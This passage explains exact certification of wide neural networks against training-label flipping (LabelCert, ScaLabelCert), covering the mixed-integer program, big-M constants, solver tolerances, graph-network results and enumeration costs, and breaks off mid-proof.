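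The KKT conditions can replace the inner problem exactly if the weights that satisfy them are the same weights that solve the problem. Any weights that satisfy the conditions are optimal because the dual is convex. It is convex for every labelling, since flipping a label only changes the signs of one row and one column of the kernel matrix, which leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. Every optimal set of weights also satisfies the conditions if Slater's condition holds, meaning that at least one choice of weights lies strictly inside all the limits. Sabanayagam and colleagues point out that $\alpha_i=C/2$ for every $i$ is such a choice, whatever the labels. The same replacement would fail for an ordinary finite network, because its loss is not convex and the optimality conditions also hold at saddle points and poor local minima that training might never reach.

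The inner problem of a bilevel program can have several optimal solutions. *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations* (Buchheim, 2023) distinguishes an optimistic version, where the outer decision-maker gets the most favourable of these solutions, from a pessimistic version, where it gets the least favourable. The two versions are equivalent for LabelCert because all optimal SVM weights give the same score.

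### Turning products into linear constraints

For each label, the program has a binary variable $y'_i\in\{0,1\}$ and sets $\tilde y_i=2y'_i-1$, so $\tilde y_i$ is either −1 or +1. The budget becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^m (1-y_i\tilde y_i)\le 2r,$$

since an unchanged label contributes 0 to the sum and a flipped label contributes 2.

The objective contains the products $\tilde y_i\alpha_i$. LabelCert replaces each by a new variable $z_i$ with the constraints

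$$-\alpha_i\le z_i\le\alpha_i,\qquad \alpha_i-2C(1-y'_i)\le z_i\le 2C\,y'_i-\alpha_i .$$

If $\tilde y_i=+1$, the last pair becomes $\alpha_i\le z_i\le 2C-\alpha_i$, which together with $z_i\le\alpha_i$ forces $z_i=\alpha_i$. If $\tilde y_i=-1$, the pair becomes $\alpha_i-2C\le z_i\le-\alpha_i$, which together with $z_i\ge-\alpha_i$ forces $z_i=-\alpha_i$. The limit $\alpha_i\le C$ is needed because, without a known upper limit on the weight, no constant could switch the constraints off in the case where they should not apply.

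The stationarity condition contains products of two labels and a weight, $\tilde y_i\tilde y_j\alpha_j$. Since $z_j$ already stands for $\tilde y_j\alpha_j$, what remains is $\tilde y_i z_j$, again a sign times a bounded number. A variable $R_{ij}$ replaces it, with

$$|R_{ij}+z_j|\le 2C\,y'_i,\qquad |R_{ij}-z_j|\le 2C(1-y'_i).$$

Each absolute value stands for a pair of linear inequalities. The second constraint forces $R_{ij}=z_j$ when $\tilde y_i=+1$, and the first forces $R_{ij}=-z_j$ when $\tilde y_i=-1$. The stationarity condition is now the linear equation $\sum_j R_{ij}Q_{ij}=1+u_i-v_i$.

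There is one $R_{ij}$ for every ordered pair of training examples, so the program has 400 for 20 labels and would have 2.5 billion for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. A smaller program is possible because $\tilde y_i^2=1$. Multiplying the stationarity condition by $\tilde y_i$ gives $\sum_j Q_{ij}z_j=\tilde y_i(1+u_i-v_i)$, which contains only $2m$ products, $\tilde y_iu_i$ and $\tilde y_iv_i$. This would use less memory but might not be faster to solve, because solving time depends mainly on the number of binary variables, which would not change.

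### The constants for complementary slackness

The equation $u_i\alpha_i=0$ means that at least one of the two numbers is zero. To express this linearly, LabelCert adds a binary variable $s_i$, which selects the number that must be zero, and it adds a binary variable $t_i$ for the other equation:

$$C\,t_i\le\alpha_i\le C-C\,s_i,\qquad u_i\le s_i\,M_{u_i},\qquad v_i\le t_i\,M_{v_i} .$$

If $s_i=0$, then $u_i$ must be 0 and the weight is free. If $s_i=1$, the weight must be 0 and $u_i$ can be as large as $M_{u_i}$. Likewise, $t_i=1$ fixes the weight at $C$ and allows a shortfall of up to $M_{v_i}$. This is called a big-M formulation, after the constants $M_{u_i}$ and $M_{v_i}$. Each constant has to be at least as large as any value its variable must take, or the program excludes valid solutions.

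Finding such constants is a well-known difficulty. People often choose them by rules of thumb, and when a constant is too small, the solver can return an answer that is not optimal or not even feasible for the original problem. For bilevel problems in which both levels are linear, Kleinert, Labbé and colleagues (2019) proved in *There's No Free Lunch* that neither of two natural tests of whether a constant is large enough can be carried out efficiently in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They concluded that a correct constant cannot be computed efficiently either. Buchheim showed that this does not follow, because some valid constant for such a problem is easy to compute even if checking a given one is hard. But the bound behind Buchheim's constants contains the factorial of the number of constraints, so they can be enormous.

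LabelCert's inner problem is quadratic, so these theorems do not apply to it directly, but the big-M step is the same and a user has the same need for valid constants. Sabanayagam and colleagues derive them from the structure of the SVM. Since every weight is at most $C$, no margin can lie outside the range from $-C\sum_j|Q_{ij}|$ to $+C\sum_j|Q_{ij}|$. The excess $u_i$ over 1 and the shortfall $v_i$ below 1 therefore never need to exceed

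$$M_{u_i}=C\sum_{j=1}^m|Q_{ij}|-1,\qquad M_{v_i}=C\sum_{j=1}^m|Q_{ij}|+1 .$$

In the three-point example, the row sums of the kernel are 1.8, 1.8 and 1, so $M_u$ is 0.8, 0.8 and 0, and $M_v$ is 2.8, 2.8 and 2. Computing these constants requires only the kernel matrix and $C$.

If $C\sum_j|Q_{ij}|$ is less than 1, the formula gives a negative $M_{u_i}$, which forces $s_i$ and $u_i$ to be 0. The program is still correct, because no labelling can then bring the example's margin up to 1, and both variables should be 0. If $C\sum_j|Q_{ij}|$ is less than 1 for every training example, all the weights equal $C$ under every labelling. ScaLabelCert uses this case.

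Smaller constants are also valid, although Sabanayagam and colleagues call these the tightest possible. Their argument lets every term of the margin take either sign, but an example's contribution to its own margin, $\alpha_iQ_{ii}$, is never negative. A shortfall occurs only when $\alpha_i=C$, so $M_{v_i}$ can be smaller by $2CQ_{ii}$. An excess occurs only when $\alpha_i=0$, so $M_{u_i}$ can be smaller by $CQ_{ii}$. For points 1 and 2 in the example, this lowers $M_v$ from 2.8 to 0.8, which equals the shortfall when the attacker flips label 1. Smaller constants give a solver tighter bounds, but how much time they would save here is an open question.

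### The theorem and what a solver does with it

The complete program minimises $\operatorname{sign}(\hat p_t)\sum_i z_iQ_{ti}$ over all the variables, subject to the constraints above. Sabanayagam and colleagues prove that, with valid constants, the prediction for $t$ is robust to $r$ flips if and only if the optimum is positive. Every labelling within the budget extends to a feasible solution whose objective value is the score of an SVM retrained on that labelling, and every feasible solution arises in this way. The solver therefore accounts for retraining on every allowed labelling without listing them all. In the three-point example, the optimum for $r=1$ is −0.1, and the solver also returns the attack that achieves it.

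The theorem gives a yes-or-no result for one budget, so finding the certified radius takes a separate run for each budget tried. Alternatively, one can keep the same constraints, require the score to be zero or have the opposite sign, and minimise the number of flips. The radius is then one less than the minimum. Mohgaonkar and colleagues chose this second form for ScaLabelCert because their ensemble certificates depend on the smallest number of flips that overturns each member's prediction.

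The program has $3m$ binary variables, with $m$ each for the labels, $s$ and $t$. The attacker chooses only the labels, since training determines the weights, which in turn determine the possible values of $s$ and $t$. But the solver has no separate procedure for training an SVM, so it has to search for suitable values of $s$ and $t$. Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore attribute most of the difficulty of LabelCert's program to the KKT conditions.

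A MILP solver typically begins by letting the binary variables take fractional values, which turns the program into an ordinary linear program that it can solve quickly. The minimum of this linear program is a lower bound on the true minimum. The solver then picks a binary variable, fixes it at 0 in one copy of the problem and at 1 in another, and repeats the process on each copy. It discards a copy once the copy's lower bound is at least as large as the best value found so far. For label flips, the early bounds are likely to be weak. A label variable of one half makes $\tilde y_i=0$ and uses only half a flip, so with fractional values a budget of $r$ flips is enough to set $2r$ labels to 0. The constraints on $z_i$ and $R_{ij}$ also allow values that no real labelling would produce. The solver may have to split on many variables before it rules out these fractional solutions, and in the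 worst case the number of copies grows exponentially with the number of binary variables.

### One attack on a whole test set

For a collective certificate, LabelCert keeps the constraints on labels, weights and training, and adds a score $p_t=\sum_i z_iQ_{ti}$ and a binary variable $c_t$ for every test point. The variable $c_t$ is 1 if the prediction for test point $t$ changes, and the program maximises $\sum_t c_t$. The training constraints appear only once because all test points share the same retrained SVM.

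The program also needs constraints that tie $c_t$ to the sign of $p_t$. No score can exceed $h_t=C\sum_i|Q_{ti}|$ in absolute value. For a test point with a positive clean score, the constraints are

$$p_t\le h_t(1-c_t),\qquad p_t\ge -h_t\,c_t .$$

The constraints force $p_t\le0$ if $c_t=1$ and $p_t\ge0$ if $c_t=0$. If the clean score is negative, both inequalities on $p_t$ are reversed. With $T$ test points, the program has $3m+T$ binary variables.

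The three-point example can be extended with a second test point, whose similarities to the training points are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Its clean score is about 1.18. Flipping label 1 lowers the score to 1.0 and flipping label 2 lowers it to 0.8, but flipping label 3 lowers it to −0.62. One flip can therefore change either test point's prediction, so the sample-wise program certifies neither. But flipping label 1 changes only the original test point's prediction, and flipping label 3 changes only the new one's. The collective program therefore returns a maximum of 1 changed prediction, which gives a certified ratio of 50% at a budget of one flip.

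The maximum applies to the whole test set, so certifying a different or larger set requires a new run. Dividing the test set into batches, solving each exactly and adding up the maxima gives a valid upper limit, but it could overstate the damage because the attacker gets a separate labelling for each batch. A user who can't solve the full program could report this total as a conservative collective certificate. With batches of a single test point, it reduces to the sample-wise result.

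### More than two classes

An SVM separates two classes, so LabelCert handles $K$ classes with the one-vs-all method. For each class it trains one SVM, with label +1 for the examples of that class and −1 for all others, and it predicts the class whose SVM gives the highest score. Changing a training label from class A to class B changes the example's label in only two of the $K$ SVMs, from +1 to −1 in A's and from −1 to +1 in B's.

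The exact program includes all $K$ training problems at once. Each example has a binary variable $\tilde y'^{\,c}_i$ for every class $c$, with the constraint that exactly one of them equals 1. This constraint keeps the $K$ sets of labels consistent, so the attacker can't show one SVM an example as class B and another SVM the same example as class C. The budget constraint counts the examples whose class has changed, so a flip costs one unit even though it alters two SVMs:

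$$\sum_{i=1}^m\Big(1-\sum_{c=1}^K y'^{\,c}_i\,\tilde y'^{\,c}_i\Big)\le r .$$

Given the labels, the $K$ SVMs train independently of each other, so their KKT conditions are simply the two-class conditions written $K$ times.

The attacker succeeds if any other class catches up with the originally predicted class $\hat c$. The program therefore minimises $p_{\hat c}-p^*$, where $p^*$ is the highest score among the other classes. A maximum is not linear, so Sabanayagam and colleagues add a binary variable $b_c$ for each of the $K-1$ rivals, require that exactly one of them equal 1, and set

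$$p^*\ge p_c,\qquad p^*\le p_c+(1-b_c)\cdot 2C\sum_{i=1}^m|Q_{ti}| .$$

For the rival with $b_c=1$, the two constraints give $p^*=p_c$. For the other rivals, the upper limit has no effect because two scores can't differ by more than $2C\sum_i|Q_{ti}|$. As before, the prediction is robust exactly when the optimum is positive.

This program has $3Km+K-1$ binary variables. Cora-ML, with seven classes and ten labelled nodes per class, needs 1,476, while the two-class version of the dataset, with 20 labelled nodes in total, needs 60. Adding classes increases the number because it means more SVMs and usually more labelled examples. CIFAR-10, with ten classes and 50,000 labels, would need 1,500,009.

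Sabanayagam and colleagues also give a relaxed certificate that treats the classes separately. It uses a two-class program for each class to find the lowest score the attacker can force for the predicted class and the highest score the attacker can force for each other class, allowing all $r$ flips in each program. If the predicted class's lowest score is above every other class's highest score, the prediction is robust. This requires solving $K$ programs with $3m$ binary variables each, which is usually far easier than solving one program $K$ times as large.

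The relaxed certificate is sound but conservative, because it lets the attacker use a different labelling against each class. Suppose there are ten training examples, each with a self-similarity of 1 and no similarity to the others, and $C=1$, so all weights are 1 under every labelling. Five examples of class A each have a similarity of 0.3 to the test point, four examples of class B have 0.2 each, and one example of class C has 0.5. The scores are 0.2 for A, −1.2 for B and −1.8 for C. With one flip, the attacker can either lower A's score to −0.4 by relabelling an A example, or raise B's score to −0.2 by relabelling the C example as B. The relaxed certificate fails because −0.2 is above −0.4, even though the two scores come from different flips and the attacker has only one. The best attack with one flip relabels an A example as B, which gives A a score of −0.4 and B a score of −0.6. A still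 wins, so the exact program certifies the prediction.

The gap is often small in practice. On six-class Citeseer, Sabanayagam and colleagues report relaxed certified accuracies at most 0.6 percentage points below the exact ones. They suggest that the most effective attack usually relabels examples of the predicted class as the runner-up class. One such labelling both lowers the predicted class's score and raises the runner-up's, so letting the attacker choose separate labellings adds little. It makes a difference in the ten-example case only because the example most similar to the test point belongs to a third class.

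| Program | Binary variables | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One test point, two classes | $3m$ | 60 for 20 labels |
| Whole test set, two classes | $3m+T$ | 110 for 20 labels and 50 test points |
| One test point, $K$ classes, exact | $3Km+K-1$ | 1,476 for 70 labels and 7 classes |
| One test point, $K$ classes, relaxed | $3m$ in each of $K$ programs | 210 in each of 7 programs |

### Implementation errors that break exactness

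The theorem assumes valid constants and exact arithmetic, and it concerns the true optimum. An implementation can use invalid constants, make rounding errors, or miss the optimum, and still return a plausible number.

A big-M constant that is too small produces false certificates. In the three-point example, suppose a user sets $M_v$ to 0.5 for every training point. Flipping label 1 leads to shortfalls of 0.8, which the program now forbids, so the solver never considers this labelling. The same happens when label 2 is flipped. The worst remaining attack flips label 3 and leaves a score of 0.32, so the program certifies the prediction at one flip although its true radius is 0. The solver gives no warning, because it has correctly solved the program it was given. Users who modify LabelCert, for instance by adding a bias to the SVM or setting different limits for different examples, have to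 derive the constants again.

Very large constants cause the opposite error. Solvers use floating-point numbers and accept small violations. Gurobi by default treats a variable as a whole number if it is within $10^{-5}$ of an integer, and allows constraint violations of up to $10^{-6}$, according to its *Tolerances and User-Scaling*. A binary variable that should be 0 can therefore take the value 0.0000099999, and with a constant of $10^6$, the variable it is supposed to hold at zero can then reach 9.999.

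In LabelCert, such a leak can let the solver accept weights that training would not produce. Suppose a user sets $M_v$ to $10^6$ in the three-point example and the attacker flips label 3. The solver treats a value of $10^{-6}$ for $t_1$ and $t_2$ as zero, but that value permits shortfalls of 1, so the solver can accept weights close to 0, 0 and 1. Those weights give a score of about −0.4, while an SVM trained on these labels gives +0.32, so the solver would report an attack that doesn't exist. Gurobi recommends using the smallest constant that the problem allows. If no small constant is available, it suggests indicator constraints, which state the condition directly ("if this binary variable is 0, that variable is 0") but often take longer to solve.

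Gurobi's tolerances are absolute, so the scale of the variables matters too. For six-class Citeseer, Sabanayagam and colleagues chose $C=0.0001$ for all the networks they list. Every weight $\alpha_i$ then lies between 0 and 0.0001, and a violation of $10^{-6}$ is 1% of that range. A user can avoid this without changing the scores or predictions by working with $\alpha_i/C$, which lies between 0 and 1, and multiplying the kernel by $C$.

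Ties can also make the certificate inexact. LabelCert counts a score of exactly zero as a success for the attacker, but if the deployed classifier assigns such a score to class +1, an attack that lowers a positive score to exactly zero does not change the prediction. LabelCert may then understate the radius of that prediction. The certificate is still sound, but it is exact only for a classifier that treats ties the same way. In floating-point arithmetic, the same problem affects scores very close to zero, because rounding can determine their sign. It is safest to report an optimum within the numerical error of zero as undecided.

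Users are most likely to go wrong by stopping the solver early, because hard instances can run for a very long time. During minimisation, the solver keeps the best solution found so far and a proven lower bound. The prediction is robust if the lower bound is above zero, and not robust if the best solution has a score of zero or less. If the best score is positive and the lower bound is negative, the result is undecided. A script that reads only the best score after a time limit would count undecided cases as robust, and some of those certificates could be false. Counting them as non-robust is sound but conservative.

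Gurobi's default stopping rule is harmless here. With *MIPGap* at its default, the solver stops and reports an optimal result when the gap between the best score and the lower bound is less than 0.01% of the best score. If the best score is positive, a lower bound that close to it is also positive. The default is harmless for the collective program too if fewer than 10,000 predictions change, because the gap is then less than one prediction and the number of changed predictions must be whole.

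Since only the sign matters for a single test point, a user can also stop the solver early without losing exactness. According to Gurobi's *Parameter Reference*, the BestBdStop setting ends the run as soon as the proven bound reaches a chosen value, so a value slightly above zero ends it once robustness is certain. BestObjStop does the same for the best solution found, so a value slightly below zero ends the run once the solver has found an attack. The pages for both settings advise adding a small tolerance to the chosen value because of rounding.

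A "not robust" answer is easier to check than a "robust" one because it comes with a labelling. A reviewer can count the flips, retrain the SVM on those labels and see whether the prediction changes. Retraining takes one short convex optimisation, and the check exposes any attack that exists only because of numerical tolerances. A "robust" answer comes with no such evidence, so the reviewer has to trust the constants, the code and the solver's bound.

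For small training sets, enumerating the possible labellings can independently check the "robust" answers. Twenty labels in two classes have only 21,700 labellings within five flips, and an SVM with 20 training points trains very quickly. Each retrained SVM also scores all the test points at once, so a single pass through the labellings checks both the sample-wise and the collective results. Sabanayagam and colleagues call enumeration infeasible beyond one or two flips, which is true of large training sets.

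## What LabelCert found on graph networks and what it cost

Sabanayagam and colleagues tested LabelCert on node classification, the task of predicting the classes of a graph's unlabelled nodes from a few labelled ones. The task suits the method because the size of the integer program depends on the number of labelled nodes, and a graph with thousands of nodes may have only 20 that are labelled.

### The experiments

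Most of the graphs had two classes. Five were made by keeping only the two largest classes of a larger graph: the citation networks Cora-ML, Citeseer and Cora, and Wiki-CS and Chameleon, whose nodes are Wikipedia pages. Polblogs, a network of political blogs, already has two classes. The researchers also generated 200-node graphs from two random models. In one, the contextual stochastic block model (CSBM), two nodes have a 3.17% chance of a link if they belong to the same class and 0.74% otherwise. For the multi-class certificates, the researchers used all seven classes of Cora-ML and all six of Citeseer.

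Each class had 10 labelled nodes, except in six-class Citeseer, where each had 20. A two-class graph therefore had 20 labels, so a budget of 5% allowed one flip, 10% allowed two and 30% allowed six.

They certified seven graph architectures and, for comparison, an MLP, which ignores the links. Besides GCN and SGC, they certified GraphSAGE and GIN, which combine a node's features with its neighbours' in other ways, and APPNP, which spreads information along the links much as Google's PageRank does. The last two, Skip-PC and Skip-α, are GCNs with skip connections, which carry information past a layer. All the networks were infinitely wide, and most had one hidden layer.

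LabelCert computed sample-wise certificates for every unlabelled node. On real graphs, it computed collective certificates for a random sample of 50 unlabelled nodes, so each prediction accounts for two percentage points. The results are averages over five random seeds, or three for the multi-class graphs.

### Attacks on a single prediction

On two-class Cora-ML with one flipped label, sample-wise certified accuracy was 79.1% for APPNP, 52.8% for GraphSAGE and 22.7% for the MLP. The MLP was also the least accurate model before any attack, so part of the gap comes from mistakes it makes even without poisoned labels.

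With four flips, no model had any robust predictions on this graph. On two-class Citeseer, the same happened with three. Because the certificates are exact, a successful attack must exist for every test node with that many flips. On CSBM graphs, most models also had no robust predictions at four flips, but Skip-PC reached that point at five and SGC at six.

### Attacks on a whole test set

Collective certificates gave much higher figures than sample-wise ones. With four flips on two-class Cora-ML, where the sample-wise result was zero, every graph network had a collective certified ratio above 40% except GIN, at 38.0%. The table gives the ratios for some of the models, in percent.

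| Graph and model | 1 flip | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, GCN | 86.4 | 55.6 | 46.8 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 41.6 | 8.4 |
| Cora-ML, SGC | 88.8 | 63.2 | 49.6 | 46.0 | 45.2 | 42.0 | 8.4 |
| Cora-ML, APPNP | 89.6 | 62.4 | 45.6 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 38.8 | 0.4 |
| Cora-ML, MLP | 66.0 | 44.0 | 40.0 | 38.8 | 37.6 | 34.4 | 17.2 |
| Citeseer, GCN | 65.6 | 50.0 | 41.6 | 35.6 | 29.2 | 21.6 | 6.8 |
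| Polblogs, GCN | 73.2 | 42.4 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 4.4 |
| CSBM, GCN | 85.7 | 67.0 | 48.0 | 44.7 | 40.8 | 34.7 | 2.9 |
| CSBM, SGC | 93.5 | 88.9 | 82.3 | 67.0 | 50.0 | 27.6 | 1.2 |

The gap between the sample-wise and collective results probably arises because the same label flips have opposite effects on nodes in different classes. To move a node from class A to class B, an attacker would typically relabel A examples as B, which also makes the nodes already in B harder to move to A. Four flips can move any one node in either direction, but they may not be able to move nodes in both directions at once.

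In several rows the ratio falls steeply at first and then hardly changes between about three and six flips. Sabanayagam and colleagues call this a plateau and say its cause is unclear. The plateau is flattest for Polblogs, whose nodes have no features. Adding links to the synthetic graphs can also produce a plateau, but the links can't be the whole cause, because the MLP's ratio on CSBM barely changes between three and four flips (43.8% and 43.4%).

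The direction of the label flips might also explain the plateau, although the researchers don't propose this. Suppose a few flips are enough to push every test node into class B. Only nodes that were already predicted as B keep their predictions, and more flips in the same direction have no further effect. An attacker would choose the direction that leaves the smaller group unchanged. If a model assigns nodes to the two classes equally often, the smaller group in a random sample of 50 averages about 22 nodes, or 44%. The GCN plateaus at about 44% on Cora-ML and 42% on Polblogs.

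This explanation doesn't fit every row. The GCN's ratio on Citeseer keeps falling, and SGC's on CSBM drops from 67.0% to 27.6% between four and six flips, though the standard deviations are 16 to 21 points. In those cases the attacker must be able to reverse some predictions of each class at the same time. The explanation is easy to test because the solver returns the worst labelling along with the ratio. If the explanation is right, retraining on that labelling at the plateau should put nearly all test nodes in one class.

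At 20 flips, the ratio is zero for every model, because reversing all the labels leaves the SVM's weights unchanged and changes the sign of every score.

### Architecture and graph structure

The most robust architecture varied by graph. In the sample-wise results, it was APPNP on two-class Cora-ML, Skip-PC on two-class Citeseer and SGC on CSBM. On each graph, the ranking of architectures stayed nearly the same across budgets.

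Many differences between architectures are too small to support a ranking. Each certificate is exact, but results still vary from seed to seed. With one flip on Cora-ML, the collective ratios of the seven graph networks range from 80.4% to 89.6%, with standard deviations of 4 to 8 points. Sabanayagam and colleagues note that at two flips APPNP is the most robust network sample-wise and SGC the most robust collectively, but SGC's collective lead over APPNP is 0.8 points, or two predictions out of 250.

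MCML's *From Vulnerable to Verified* (2025), a summary from the research centre to which three of the four researchers belong, states that linear activations improve robustness, but the results are mixed. The evidence comes mainly from comparing SGC with GCN, and some of it is strong. SGC's collective ratio was 89.6% against GCN's 42.4% with two flips on Polblogs, and 82.3% against 48.0% with three flips on CSBM. In each comparison, C was the same for both networks. But GCN did better on Wiki-CS at three flips (54.4% against 48.4%) and on CSBM at six, and on two-class Citeseer the two were never more than four points apart. The paper's wording, that a linear activation is as good as or better than ReLU, fits the results better, though it also has exceptions.

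The finding that depth reduces robustness is harder to interpret. The researchers compared networks with one, two and four hidden layers and found that extra layers usually lowered the certified ratio and sometimes made no difference. But they chose C separately for each depth, and for the GCN on CSBM it was 0.001 with one hidden layer and 0.25 with two or four. A larger C gives single labels more influence, so it may account for some of the loss. SGC and Skip-PC are a cleaner test on CSBM because their C was the same at every depth. On Cora-ML, where the GCN's C changed little, two layers were worse than one, but four were better than one at small budgets. At each depth, the GCNs with skip connections were at least as robust as the plain GCN.

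Graph structure made the networks more robust to small attacks but less robust to large ones. With small budgets, robustness rose on synthetic graphs when the researchers added links, and also when they added links only between nodes of the same class. On Cora-ML it rose when they gave the links more weight in the GCN or APPNP. With larger budgets, these changes lowered robustness. In the table, APPNP has the highest ratio on Cora-ML at one flip and the lowest at ten, where the MLP has the highest. Links between similar nodes may let several training labels support each prediction, so that the correct labels outweigh a few false ones. Once half the labels are false, the same links would spread the attacker's labels.

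### Six classes

The networks were much more fragile with six classes. Citeseer had 120 labels, so a 1% budget allowed one flip. The table gives sample-wise certified accuracy from the exact certificate, in percent.

| Model | No flips | 1 flip | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 66.0 | 10.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SGC | 65.3 | 35.3 | 9.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Skip-α | 63.3 | 20.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Skip-PC | 66.7 | 20.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

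If one label flip is allowed, the GCN's certified accuracy falls from 66% to 10.7%. For about five in six of the correct predictions, at least one of the 600 possible flips would change the prediction. The figure is sample-wise, meaning each prediction is checked separately against every flip, so no single flip necessarily lowers ordinary accuracy that far.

The relaxed certificate fell short of the exact one only for SGC, at 34.7% instead of 35.3% with one flip and 8.7% instead of 9.3% with two. This agreement was partly guaranteed, because the relaxed certificate can never exceed the exact one and so must match it wherever the exact result is zero. The two matched in six of the eight comparisons where the exact result was above zero. All eight involve at most three flips on one dataset, so it is unclear how tight the relaxation would be for models that withstand more flips.

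### Time and memory

Sabanayagam and colleagues ran everything on ordinary processors, without graphics cards. They report these costs:

| Certificate | Data | Solving time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test node, two classes | Cora-ML, Citeseer | seconds to minutes | under 2 GB |
| One test node, exact multi-class | Citeseer, 120 labels | 1 to 30 minutes | up to 3 GB |
| One test node, relaxed multi-class | Cora-ML, 70 labels | 20 minutes on average, rarely up to 6 hours | not given |
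| Fifty test nodes together, two classes | Cora-ML, 20 labels | 4.2 hours on average, from seconds to 3 days | 2.8 GB on average, from 1 to 25 GB |

Certifying every node in a graph can take days or weeks of computing. Two-class Cora-ML has 1,225 unlabelled nodes, so certifying all of them at seven budgets means solving 8,575 programs for one architecture and one seed. At a minute each, they would take about six days to run one after another, though they are independent and can run in parallel. At 20 minutes per node, the relaxed certificate would take about 38 days to cover all 2,740 unlabelled nodes of the full Cora-ML at a single budget.

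The exact certificate for seven-class Cora-ML did not finish in a reasonable time, even though its program has fewer binary variables (1,476) than the one for six-class Citeseer (2,165). The researchers attribute the difference in solving time to the SVM's regularization parameter C, which was 0.003 or 0.004 on Cora-ML and 0.0001 on Citeseer. This is plausible because a small C keeps many of the SVM's weights at their upper limit whatever the labels are, so the solver has fewer weights to determine. A user therefore can't predict the solving time from the number of labels and classes alone.

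Published estimates of the method's limit vary for the same reason. Gosch and colleagues put it at 20 to 40 labels in one place and 100 to 200 in another, while Mohgaonkar and colleagues put it at a few hundred. The number of nodes is a poor guide to the limit, although Sabanayagam and colleagues describe it as graphs the size of Cora-ML or Citeseer. Their two-class subset of Wiki-CS has 4,660 nodes, more than either of those graphs, and they certified it with 20 labels. With 30% of the nodes labelled, as in most of Gosch and colleagues' experiments, Citeseer has 633 labels and Cora-ML has 843, more than any of the estimates given in labels.

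### When trying every labelling is enough

Enumeration can do more than check the solver's answers. It is feasible beyond one or two flips in Sabanayagam and colleagues' own two-class experiments, although they consider it infeasible. With twenty labels, there are only 60,460 labellings within six flips, and 1,048,576 in all.

With $m$ labels and $K$ classes, the number of labellings within $r$ flips is

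$$\sum_{k=0}^{r}\binom{m}{k}(K-1)^k .$$

The table shows how fast this grows. The times assume that one processor core checks a labelling in a millisecond, which should be realistic for 20 labels but is optimistic for 120.

| Labels | Classes | Flips | Labellings | Time on one core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6 | 60,460 | 1 minute |
| 20 | 2 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes |
| 40 | 2 | 6 | 4.6 million | 77 minutes |
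| 40 | 2 | 12 | 9.1 billion | 106 days |
| 100 | 2 | 5 | 79 million | 22 hours |
| 100 | 2 | 10 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 600 years |
| 120 | 6 | 3 | 35 million | 10 hours |
| 120 | 6 | 6 | 5.8 × 10¹³ | 1,800 years |

For 20 labels, enumeration looks better than the solver. One pass through all the labellings gives every sample-wise and collective result at every budget. Even at ten milliseconds per labelling, the pass would take about three hours on one core, while the solver took 4.2 hours on average for a single collective program. Enumeration also needs no big-M constants, and its running time is predictable.

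Exact certification of six-class Citeseer is feasible for up to three flips, which covers every non-zero result in the exact table. In the one-vs-all method, each class's SVM depends only on which examples are labelled as that class. Three flips can change the membership of at most three examples, so each class has 288,101 possible sets of two-class labels. All six classes need about 1.7 million training runs, and each of the 35 million labellings then requires only looking up and comparing six stored scores.

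Enumeration stops being practical at around 10 billion labellings, which would take about 116 days on one core or a little over a day on a hundred. Two-class problems reach that number at about twelve flips with 40 labels and at six or seven with 100. A six-class problem with 120 labels reaches it at four or five flips, unless one uses the shortcut. Beyond 10 billion, an exact method has to rule out many labellings at once, as LabelCert's solver does with its bounds. Few of the published LabelCert results are for problems with that many labellings.

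### Whether the certification problem is itself hard

Solving MILPs is NP-hard in general, but this does not prove that certifying a wide network against label flips is NP-hard, because easy problems can also be written as MILPs. For example, choosing the three largest numbers from a list can be written as a MILP with one binary variable per number, but it can also be solved by sorting the list.

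There seems to be no proof that the certification problem itself is NP-hard. Such a proof would have to show how to turn every instance of some known hard problem into a kernel, a set of labels, a value of C and a flip budget, so that the certificate's answer also solves the original instance. Sabanayagam and colleagues say that the MILP dominates the computation and is NP-hard to solve. Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe computing LabelCert's certificate as NP-hard, also citing the worst-case difficulty of MILPs.

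Sabanayagam and colleagues also argue that because exact certification against test-time attacks is NP-hard even with a fixed model, it must be inherently difficult when training is involved. But the test-time result concerns networks with arbitrary fixed parameters, while LabelCert's model is a kernel SVM whose inputs never change. Neither problem is a special case of the other, so the hardness of one does not determine whether the other is hard.

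The difficulty of deciding whether a successful attack exists has an upper limit. The problem is in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check, because retraining the SVM on a proposed attack takes only polynomial time.

Some instances are easy. If C is small enough, the weights are the same for every labelling, and sorting can replace the solver. There is another easy case at the opposite extreme. Suppose C is so large that every training example ends up with a margin of exactly 1 under every labelling, as in the earlier example with two training points and C of at least 2. The stationarity condition then becomes $\sum_j Q_{ij}z_j=\tilde y_i$, where $z_j=\tilde y_j\alpha_j$. If the kernel matrix is invertible, the score is

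$$p_t=Q_t^{\top}Q^{-1}\tilde y .$$

This is the kernel regression formula with λ = 0. Each label flip shifts the score by a fixed amount, so the best attack first flips the labels that shift the score most.

A proof of hardness would have to use the instances in between, where one flip can move other training examples across the margin and so change the effect of the next flip. It is an open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for those instances. LabelCert's three-day runs show only that one solver performed poorly with one formulation, on problems small enough to solve by enumeration.

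## Exact certificates in polynomial time and the conditions they need

LabelCert is slow because a label flip can change the weights of other training examples, which changes the effect of the next flip. In April 2026 Mohgaonkar and colleagues presented ScaLabelCert, which certifies two kinds of very wide network in which flips never change these weights. One is trained on the hinge loss with a sufficiently small C, and the other on the regularised squared loss with any λ. In both, each flip shifts the score by a fixed amount, so sorting the flips by their effect finds the best attack. ScaLabelCert was the first exact certificate for neural networks against label flipping that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of labels.

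### When every training example has the same weight

For the hinge loss, the method depends on a theorem about the SVM's weights. If

$$C\cdot\max_i\sum_{j=1}^n|Q_{ij}|\;\le\;1,$$

then $\alpha_i=C$ for every training example, whatever the labels are. The sum runs over one row of the kernel matrix, so it adds up one training example's similarities to all of them, ignoring signs.

The proof looks at how the dual objective changes as one weight increases. Its slope with respect to $\alpha_i$ is

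$$y_i\sum_{j=1}^n y_j\,\alpha_j\,Q_{ij}-1 .$$

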